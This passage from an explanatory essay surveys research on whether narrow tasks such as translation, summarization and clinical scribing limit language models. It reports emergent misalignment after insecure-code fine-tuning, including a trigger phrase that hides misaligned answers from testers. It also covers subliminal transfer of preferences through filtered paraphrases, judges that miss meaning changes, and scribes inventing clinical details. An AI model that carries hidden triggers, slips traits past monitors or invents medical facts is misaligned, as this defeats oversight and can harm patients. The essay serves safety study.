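Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions on subjects other than code. The model gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20% of the time on a chosen set of these questions, including claims that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

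In that study's controls, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The damage therefore seems to come from the examples' implication that the assistant is willing to deceive its user, which the model applied well beyond programming. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The misaligned answers also appeared only with the phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have missed them.

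Fine-tuning a model on honest translations is much like the researchers' training on secure code, so a company that does it has no particular reason to expect this result. But the study shows that training on a narrow task can have broad effects. The network that learns the task also produces all of the model's other output.

The premise that optimizing a system for a task focuses it on that task can therefore mean that the system will nearly always do the task on ordinary inputs, which fine-tuning often achieves. It can also mean, as Drexler predicted, that the system will lack other abilities. Adapting a general model does not achieve this, at least in the ways that developers have adapted these models. As far as is known, no developer penalized wasted computation strongly enough to remove the abilities that these systems did not need. Google had a dedicated translator and moved to a general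 model because the general model was better at idioms.

### Models that only ever learned to translate

Smaller systems fit his description better. Sun and Miceli-Barone prepared their test questions with mBART-50, a model fine-tuned specifically for translation and never taught to follow general instructions. They chose it because it has "no tendency to answer questions". They did not attack it with planted instructions, so this observation applies only to ordinary use.

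Nishimwe and colleagues compared a model of this type, the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB, with general models. NLLB's users can only supply a sentence and choose the languages; they cannot give it instructions, and it was not trained to follow them. On three of the four collections of posts, NLLB translated less well than LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On the fourth it did much better than they did, largely because many posts opened with a list of usernames, which NLLB mostly kept and the general models tended to leave out.

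Tower, the third language model in that study, falls between the two kinds. Its developers built it on Llama 2 and fine-tuned it for translation. When the researchers put style guidelines in its prompt, its translations hardly changed, and, unlike LLaMA-3.1-8B, it did not refuse texts. This suggests that enough training on translation can weaken a general model's tendency to follow instructions. However, the guidelines covered matters such as spelling and hashtags, and they were in the prompt rather than in the text to be translated. A model that ignores such guidelines might still answer a question hidden in the text.

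So a translator that does nothing but translate is possible, and people have used such systems for years. mBART-50 and NLLB stay narrow because nobody trained them to do anything else. Drexler gave a somewhat different reason, that optimization focuses a translator's wide knowledge of the world on translating. The narrowness of mBART-50 and NLLB is closer to the restriction that Bengio and colleagues proposed, which Drexler did not expect to last in translators.

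## Summaries and clinical notes: additions, omissions and changed emphasis

Unlike a translator, who has to carry over every sentence of the source, a summarizer has to leave most of them out, and the source does not determine which ones.

Suppose a surveyor reports six facts about a house. The roof dates from 2019, the wiring meets current standards, the rear wall has a crack 4 mm wide, and the crack has not widened in two years. The surveyor puts the chance that the wall will start to move at 5%, and if it did, repairing its foundations would cost £40,000. One summary might read, "The roof dates from 2019, the wiring meets current standards, and a crack in the rear wall has not widened in two years." Another might read, "The rear wall has a crack 4 mm wide. If the wall starts to move, repairing its foundations will cost £40,000."

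Every sentence in both summaries is true, yet a buyer may offer the full price after reading the first or decide not to buy after reading the second. Someone with the whole report could multiply the cost by its probability and ask for the resulting £2,000 off the price.

There are 20 ways to choose three facts out of six. A summary that mentions a leaking roof would be unfaithful to the report, but the report does not determine which three facts to include. Summarizing therefore leaves more choice than translating, because alternative translations mean roughly the same thing. A more exact request, such as "List every defect, its likely cost and the chance of it", narrows the choice and would exclude both of the summaries above.

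### Kinds of error and how researchers count them

Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in most of the 40 men who took it, and that two of them fainted. A summary that adds "the drug also improved sleep" contains an invented fact. Researchers find invented facts by checking each sentence of the summary against the source.

A summary that doesn't mention the fainting has omitted it. To find omissions, researchers have to start from the source and check what the summary leaves out, and someone has to decide which facts were important enough to include.

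"The drug lowers blood pressure" is broader than its source because it turns a result about most of 40 men into a claim about people in general. Researchers detect this broadening from the wording, such as a change from past to present tense or a missing qualifier about who took part.

A summary can also change the emphasis, for instance by opening with the fainting and mentioning blood pressure in passing. Because no single sentence is wrong, researchers compare the whole summary with the whole source, often by having a program rate the tone of each.

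Invented facts and overbroad claims both add content that the source doesn't support. A check for unsupported text will miss omissions and changes of emphasis because they add no such content.

Automatic checks are much worse at detecting omissions than additions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error and had language models score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models told the flawed note from the clean one at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Guessing would give 0.5. Omissions are harder to detect because the note contains no statement to check against the transcript. The checks improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript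 and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

### Counting errors in 450 clinical notes

In Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, doctors checked 450 clinical notes written by a language model. The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or workflow, in which the model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors checked whether the transcripts supported each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, then checked the 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant information that the notes had left out. An error counted as major if it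 could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the note sentences, or 1.47%, and judged 84 of these (44%) to be major. They found omissions in 1,712 of the transcript sentences, or 3.45%, and judged 286 (16.7%) to be major. Because the two rates have different denominators, they are easier to compare per note: the average note had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors.

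The averages also combine very different results from individual experiments. One prompt told the model, in capitals, not to add anything that the transcript did not mention, and warned that every decision was a matter of life or death. The 25 notes written with this prompt still contained nine hallucinations, four of them major. A later prompt kept the ban, dropped the warning and gave more detailed rules on style and content. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another workflow had the model list the facts in the transcript before it wrote the note. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Listing facts helped the models in the later study to check a note, but here it led to worse notes.

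Asgari and colleagues disclose that all seven of them work at Tortus AI, a London company that develops software for writing clinical notes. The company therefore had an interest in the conclusion that better prompts can bring major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. The comparison is fair, since earlier research cited in the paper found at least one error and four omissions in the average note written by a person. But those figures came from other studies with other reviewers, and this study did not test doctors' notes in the same way.

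*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, with this study's rate the lowest. The range is probably so wide largely because the studies counted different things. A rate per sentence will be far lower than a rate per note, because an average note in this study had 29 sentences.

### Three commercial scribes and the same consultations

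An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and then writes a clinical note from the transcript. Either step can introduce errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations. The rest were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, or came from a set of American clinic visits. A language model proposed thousands of possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived.

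Two clinicians reviewed samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 out of 33. They also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rejected and judged all of them to be real errors. The strict count therefore leaves out some real errors, though clinicians checking flagged errors may be inclined to accept them. When the researchers varied the standard of review on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. When a buyer compares two scribes, their published error rates may therefore differ because they were reviewed to different standards.

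The study also helps to separate the two stages, because the researchers gave one product, Scribe A, a finished transcript and played the audio to the other two. Scribe A's errors, which appeared in 21.3% of its notes, therefore cannot have come from speech recognition. In one consultation, the doctor says that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and Scribe A's note includes the resulting advice but omits the diagnosis. In another, the doctor proposes a thumb splint and immediately replaces it with a wrist brace, but the note records the splint as fitted.

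Scribes B and C had errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. Some of these look like mishearings, as when Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Others do not, such as the physical examinations that both products recorded for telephone consultations, in which no examination could have taken place. They had recorded the patient's description as the doctor's observation. The higher rates do not show how much harm speech recognition did, because the three products also differ in other ways.

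Many of the invented details were of a kind that clinical notes usually include. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date. The account of prior and evidence would predict this, since nearly every note in a model's training data contains a name, a date and some examination findings. A scribe connected to the patient's record would already have some of these details. But even without the errors over identity and dates, 24.8% of notes contain an error, so most of the affected notes would still have errors.

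Ontario's government ran a smaller test when it chose AI scribes for doctors to buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 9 of the 20 approved systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. These figures count systems that made a mistake at least once, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that the faults were common across the market. The faults had little effect on the purchase because note accuracy made up only 4% of a bidder's possible score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%.

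### Errors that patients found

A doctor should read and approve every clinical note, but some errors get past this check. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, polled 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected 44 personal accounts. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), describes several patients who noticed errors that a professional had missed, including one who worked in healthcare and recognized a wrong diagnosis. The people who gave these accounts are not a representative sample, and Healthwatch states that it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

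The warning reached the national press at the end of August. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives four examples, shown in the table below. The article concludes that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases, but this does not fit its example of a note saying that a doctor told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

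*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the table's last case, from Australia. After an operation for kidney stones, Rebecca Green read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor. It said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a work injury and feared that the false statement would damage her case. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter, and suspected the dictation or transcription but could not establish the cause.

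| Error in the record | How speech recognition could cause it | How note-writing could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| "Null demyelination" (no nerve damage of this kind) became "demyelination" | It missed a short word | It dropped the word while condensing |
| A drug became another with a similar name | It confused two similar sounds | It replaced a rare name with a more common one |
| An instruction to get a repeat prescription disappeared | It skipped some speech | It left the instruction out as unimportant |
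| An instruction to continue Prozac appeared | It misheard another word, or wrote words when nobody spoke | It added a plausible line to the plan |
| Use of psychedelic mushrooms appeared | It misheard a phrase | It invented the drug use, or built an explanation on a misheard phrase |

Only the recording and the intermediate transcript could show which stage was at fault. In the Australian case, a misheard phrase might explain the mushrooms, but not easily the suggested link with the bleeding. A person or model composing a medical explanation probably added that link.

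According to The Next Web, British guidance from August 2026 says that a system that only transcribes speech is not a medical device, while one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be. This rule relies on the idea that a narrow task carries little risk, but a system that only transcribes would have given the patient the same false diagnosis if it had missed the word "null".

### Claims broader than their source

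An overly broad summary of a medical study can make a treatment seem to apply to patients on whom nobody has tested it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared the scope of the claims in 4,900 summaries from ten models with that of the original scientific texts. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, even though the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

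The newer models in that study tended to do worse than the older ones, which counts against the premise that failures are only errors of quality. However, all of the models are now at least a year old, so the trend may have reversed since.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common serious problem was sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The much-quoted 45% figure covers searching as well as summarizing, so it is not an error rate for summaries. The assistants had to find the news first, and one that found an outdated article could still summarize it accurately.

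### Changed emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries changed the tone of their sources. They had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary was classified differently from its source for 14.5% to 34.5% of the reviews and 21.9% to 26.2% of the interviews. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old.

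Complete reversals were rare. In GPT-3.5's summaries of interviews, 11.2% changed from negative to neutral, 8.6% from neutral to negative, and only 0.2% between positive and negative. A classifier that labels borderline cases inconsistently would also produce changes in both directions, so the totals probably overstate how often a reader would notice a difference. Changes in the reviews were more one-sided. Phi-3, the model with the highest total, turned 21.2% of them from positive to neutral and 1.6% from neutral to positive. The model may play down praise, but a set of mostly positive reviews would produce some of the same imbalance by chance.

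*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) also found a drift toward neutral. It compared models before and after training that rewards the outputs people prefer. This training reduced the variation in the summaries' sentiment by 30% to 40%. The effect was stronger in Finnish and Hungarian, which often express feeling through word endings. However, the summaries became more neutral as developers increased the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its earlier self during this training. A larger penalty should weaken the training's effects, so this result is hard to reconcile with the training being the cause.

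A summary that is more neutral than its source may be welcome for news but dangerous for a safety warning. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) treats greater neutrality as a benefit. It found that summaries from three AI browsers were mostly accurate and less negative than the articles. But some summaries were more negative or fearful, so the researchers read 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three browsers, and 70 articles without fear whose summaries were more fearful in all three. They attribute the change mainly to skewed presentation of facts from the source, and found few invented facts.

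All three browsers moved the same articles in the same direction, which suggests a shared tendency, although the researchers picked out these articles because the browsers agreed. The tendency might come from the articles, if a dull report contains one alarming fact that any editor would put first. It might also come from the models, which raises the question of whether they select content according to preferences of their own.

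## Whether the output carries the model's own preferences

Suppose two programs read the totals on invoices, and every total is really £100. One program writes £90 or £110 at random, each half the time, and the other always writes £110. Both are wrong by £10 on every invoice, so their error rates are identical. Over 1,000 invoices, the random errors largely cancel, and the sum will usually be within a few hundred pounds of the truth, but the consistent errors add up to £10,000.

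Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the scattered part variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then:

error = bias² + variance

The first program's answers average £100, so its bias is zero and its variance is 10², or 100. The second program has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its error is also 100. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of models' errors that comes from variance. That share would be 100% for the first program and 0% for the second.

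This share matters more for safety than the error rate does. People who fear a superintelligence with the wrong goals worry about errors that all push toward the same end, which random errors don't do. Random errors are also easier to catch because they change when the model runs again, which is how Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's invented sentences. A consistent lean would appear in every run, so a majority vote across runs would not remove it.

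Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But on easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and those errors were more consistent. Transcription needs little reasoning, so it may be more like the easy questions, though the researchers did not test it.

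A preference here means a tendency to favour one outcome over others, so a consistent pattern in a model's output isn't necessarily a preference. When Whisper transcribes noise as "Thank you", the error is consistent but favours no outcome. To find a preference, researchers need to see the output favour some outcome across inputs unrelated to it, and to rule out more ordinary causes, such as the wording of the request.

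### Edits that move in the same direction

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for several kinds of revision, including grammar corrections only. They then computed a single embedding for each whole text, meant to represent its meaning, and plotted how each revision moved the embedding.

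The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while all three models moved them further and in much the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. One student's draft concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

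Much of this shift may be a matter of style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, and embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. The expert comments also covered the essays' content, so a model given those comments and told to fix only the grammar had conflicting requests. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits pushed essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples and give no count. The evidence that the edits share a common direction is stronger than the evidence for what that direction means politically. Models from three companies share it, so it probably comes from something their training has in common.

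A small lean can grow if one model's output becomes the next one's input. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models that are now old rephrase a text "without modifying its meaning", then rephrase the result, and so on 50 times. They scored the texts on qualities such as rudeness and cheerfulness, and fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = I + s × initial score

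If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text toward the same score, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. For example, if I is 0.1 and s is 0.5, a text that starts at 0.8 scores 0.5 after the first chain and 0.35 after the second, and eventually settles at 0.2.

Rudeness quickly fell to almost nothing, as developers want, since they train models to avoid rude text. Cheerfulness largely kept its original spread when the models rephrased a text, but changed more when they continued it or took inspiration from it. The pull toward an attractor was generally weakest, though still present, for rephrasing, which supports the idea that a narrow task restrains a model.

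### Speeches and recipes

Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, found an apparently political pattern in translation quality. They had five models translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament debates between all pairs of 21 languages. For each language pair, they ranked eight party groups by how well the model had translated their members' speeches, from 0 points for the worst to 7 for the best. A model that treated the groups alike would average 3.5 for each. On one automatic quality measure, the centre-right EPP averaged between 5.8 and 6.7, depending on the model, and the left-wing NGL between 0.3 and 0.9.

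The differences behind these ranks can be small. In one model's translations into English, the centre-left S&D scored 41.6 BLEU and NGL 39.8. The groups also talk about different subjects, and Lerner and Yvon found that subject and party each had a separate effect. A less accurate translation of a left-wing speech also doesn't necessarily make it sound more right-wing. The results fit a model that makes more errors on some speakers than on others, which is unfair to the speakers it translates less accurately but doesn't show that the errors favour anyone's policies.

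Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, gave models a more obvious opportunity to take sides. They asked eight models from American, Chinese and French companies to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The recipe was always in English, but the request came in 17 languages, and the dish was either a national one, such as hummus, or plain pancakes. They repeated each combination ten times and collected 15,680 responses.

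The models seldom refused. All eight chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, Arabic for requests in Hebrew, and Lao for requests in Thai. Changing the one charged word could change which language a model chose. Mistral Large translated some Spanish and Portuguese requests into Russian when the word was "aggressor", but with "coloniser" it almost stopped translating into other languages. Apart from English, Russian was the most common target for nearly every model and word. No model defaulted to the language of its developer's country.

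This task is not fully input-bound, because the request does not determine the target language. The best response is to ask which language the user means, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did more often than the others. A model that translates without asking has to make a political judgement because the user has asked for one, and a human translator might well choose Russian for a Ukrainian who mentions the aggressor. Choosing Russian in that case is therefore weak evidence of a preference in the model. The Russian translations given in response to Portuguese requests are harder to explain from the request alone.

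The pancake results hint at the cause. Russian was usually the most common choice for both kinds of recipe, but the most common language took a larger share when the dish had no nationality, as the account of prior and evidence predicts for a request with fewer clues. Gorovaia and colleagues warn against inferring intent from the choices, which may reflect the training data. They ran no significance tests, and they used GPT-4o to classify the responses. Naming the target language would remove the choice, so the results apply to requests that don't specify a language and not to ordinary translation.

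### A preference hidden in paraphrases

All these studies look for bias in a text's content or quality. A model's preferences might also leave traces in a text that is entirely faithful to the source's meaning. A human reader would be unlikely to notice these traces, but another model might respond to them.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the original experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*. The teacher, a model told in its prompt that it loved owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning also passed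 that misalignment on through numbers.

Writing numbers is not an input-bound task, since nothing determines which numbers are correct. Gisler and colleagues ran the experiment with paraphrasing, which is much closer to one. They started with 1,000 sentences that mentioned no animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. In the prompt, they told the teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time. They told it to paraphrase each sentence faithfully, adding, "You are a lens, not a filter".

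They then had GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1 and discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded refusals, comments on the task and any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" or "sonar" for dolphins. To check the filter, they had GPT-5-mini rescore samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases, and it rejected only about 2% of those that had passed.

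Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. Because training on any paraphrases can shift the answers, they also trained a control copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no animal in its prompt. These neutral paraphrases raised the choice of eagles from 13.6% to 18.9%.

In a second version of the experiment, the teacher paraphrased sentences hostile to its own animal, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The table shows how often each student chose the animal. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

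| Animal | Sentences | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
| Dolphin | Hostile | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Eagle | Hostile | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |
| Owl | Unrelated | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

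The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Earlier runs with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no effect. Dolphins and eagles were also the two animals that the untrained model named most often.

The hostile sentences are a less demanding test than they appear, because the insults alone did not put a student off dolphins. The student trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of 10,000 insults chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained model. The influence of the teacher that preferred dolphins therefore had no aversion to overcome. The experiment still shows that the preference can pass through text that contradicts it.

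A few of the paraphrases were less faithful than the filter suggested. One hostile sentence about dolphins "competing violently for mates" became one about dolphins "passionately vying" for them. Gisler and colleagues found seven such softened or reversed sentences in the sample for dolphins, about 0.3% of those accepted, and two for eagles. That is probably too few to explain a rise of 18 points. They also compared the words used by the two kinds of teacher and saw no obvious clue, but no person checked the fidelity of the paraphrases as a whole.

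### How a copy picks up the preference

A language model represents each token of the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model toward some behaviour, such as talking like a pirate. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that one such vector accounts for most of the subliminal learning effect.

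They calculated two vectors, mainly in experiments with number sequences:

teacher vector = average of (activations with the animal prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

student vector = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student vector to an untrained model gave it much of the preference. Undoing the change along that vector in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing, the text passed on almost none of the preference. They repeated the paraphrase experiment with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers, and again a single vector accounted for most of the effect.

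As a hypothetical example, suppose the vector for loving dolphins makes "dolphin" a much more likely answer to questions about animals and, as a side effect, slightly raises the chance of "rapidly" over "quickly" in any sentence. A filter that removes mentions of dolphins would leave "rapidly" in the text. Training then adjusts the student to match the teacher's word choices, including the extra uses of "rapidly". If the student is a copy of the same model, a shift along the dolphin vector achieves this and also makes the student fond of dolphins.

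This would also explain why the effect depends so much on the animal. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that the student picked up a preference mainly when adding that preference's vector directly could also produce it. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor the training had any effect. A different model would probably have different side effects for the same preference, so training it on the teacher's odd word choices would not produce that preference. In line with this, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

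### How far the effect reaches

The researchers planted the preference in these paraphrases with a prompt, which also told the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal". The teacher was therefore told both to show its preference and to keep it out. A translator in ordinary use has no such prompt. Blank and colleagues did find that a similar vector carried most of the effect when they planted the preference by fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on a prompt, but the model hadn't developed that preference by itself either.

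The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's parameters, and that it depended heavily on whether the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in three models with full fine-tuning. The effect can spread beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. When an image generator used that student to interpret its prompts, it drew cats more often.

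For the safety of a translator or summarizer, the most important limitation is that the student was a model trained on the text, not a person reading it. None of these experiments tested whether people who read the dolphin paraphrases grow fonder of dolphins. If Blank and colleagues are right, there is little reason to expect that they would, because the traces act through internal structure that a copy of the model shares with the original and a human reader lacks.

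But developers also train models on such output, as they did when they built speech recognizers from Whisper's transcripts. If a company had a model translate or rephrase a large set of documents, then fine-tuned the same model on the results, the conditions would be close to those of the experiment. The premise that the system affects the world only through output that people read would then be false.

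### What a faithful meaning guarantees

Even the meaning can be hard for an automatic filter to check. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one word in each of 80 passages to make the claim stronger or more exact, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether the new passage kept the meaning of the original. One version left the rest of the passage unchanged, while in another a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence.

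The judges approved the altered claim far more often when the surrounding text was new. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 passages in the first version and 60 of 77 in the second. Across the four judges, the approval rate rose by between 23 and 60 percentage points. DeepSeek approved one passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The rewording may have introduced other changes of meaning, but these should have given the judges more reason to reject a passage.

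The judges did much better when the prompt included a short checklist of details to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope. Three of them then approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. Gisler and colleagues also gave their judges a list of many specific faults, so their filter was probably stricter than a simple question about meaning would have been.

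If a filter caught every change of meaning, though, readers of a translation that passed it would learn nothing false about what the source says. A summary that passed could still mislead them with true sentences, as with the surveyor's report. In both cases, the model would remain free to choose among equally faithful wordings. In the paraphrase experiment, the teacher's choices carried enough information about its prompt to change a copy of the model. A reviewer as strict as the second judge would still have passed about 98% of the paraphrases that made the student fonder of dolphins.

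## Output limits and checks that do bound a model

In the paraphrase experiment, filtering the model's output for meaning let a preference through. Developers can instead use an ordinary program to limit what a model can output, whatever the model computes. Such limits exist for speech recognition, summaries and short answers. They rule out some errors but have no effect on others.

### Recognizers that tie their output to the sound

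Graves et al. (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced CTC, the slice-by-slice method that some traditional document readers also use. For speech, the slices are short stretches of sound. Suppose somebody says "at" in a clip of three slices, and the network computes these invented probabilities:

| Slice | a | t | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
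| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Taking one symbol from each slice gives a string of three symbols. If "-" stands for the blank, five strings become "at" after the program merges repeats and deletes blanks: "aat", "att", "a-t", "-at" and "at-". The probability of each string is the product of its three entries, so "a-t" gets 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.224. The five probabilities add up to about 63%, which is the probability of "at". The blank also preserves double letters. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) uses the example of "hello", which needs a blank between the two l's because the program would otherwise write "helo".

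A CTC speech model has the same absolute limits on length and alphabet as those document readers. If the audio is divided into three slices, a four-letter word has a probability of exactly zero. The characters must also follow the order of the sounds. Hannun notes that this restriction makes CTC unsuitable for translation, where a word late in the source may belong early in the output.

The limit on length is loose in practice. Many recognizers use slices of 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second, so one that writes single letters could fit "thanks for watching" into less than a second of noise. The limit does rule out endless loops, which produced most of the 51,797 words that Whisper's small version inserted into partly masked recordings in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*

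Short inventions are rarer because CTC chooses each symbol independently and so learns a weaker language prior. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the transcript starts with "A", the next letter is more likely to be another "A", but CTC can't use that information.

Whisper large-v3 wrote text for nearly all of the city noise clips that Wang and colleagues tested, but a CTC recognizer did so for only 13.52% of them. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,058 recordings, most of them degraded, through a CTC recognizer and a transducer, which, unlike CTC, takes account of the text already written. A program flagged transcripts that differed sharply from the correct one, and a language model then classified one of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts and eight of the 116 flagged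 transducer transcripts as fluent inventions. The transducer had, for example, turned "dinosaur" into "diamond sword". The two recognizers were also trained on different data, so CTC may not explain the whole difference.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

An extractive summarizer only chooses which source sentences a program will copy, so it cannot add an illness or a profit figure that the source doesn't contain. If the model chooses three sentences out of 30 and the program keeps them in order, there are 4,060 possible summaries. The choice carries about 12 bits of information, compared with up to 1,561 bits for a 100-token summary in the model's own words. The summary might include a question planted in the source, but it could include the answer only if the source did.

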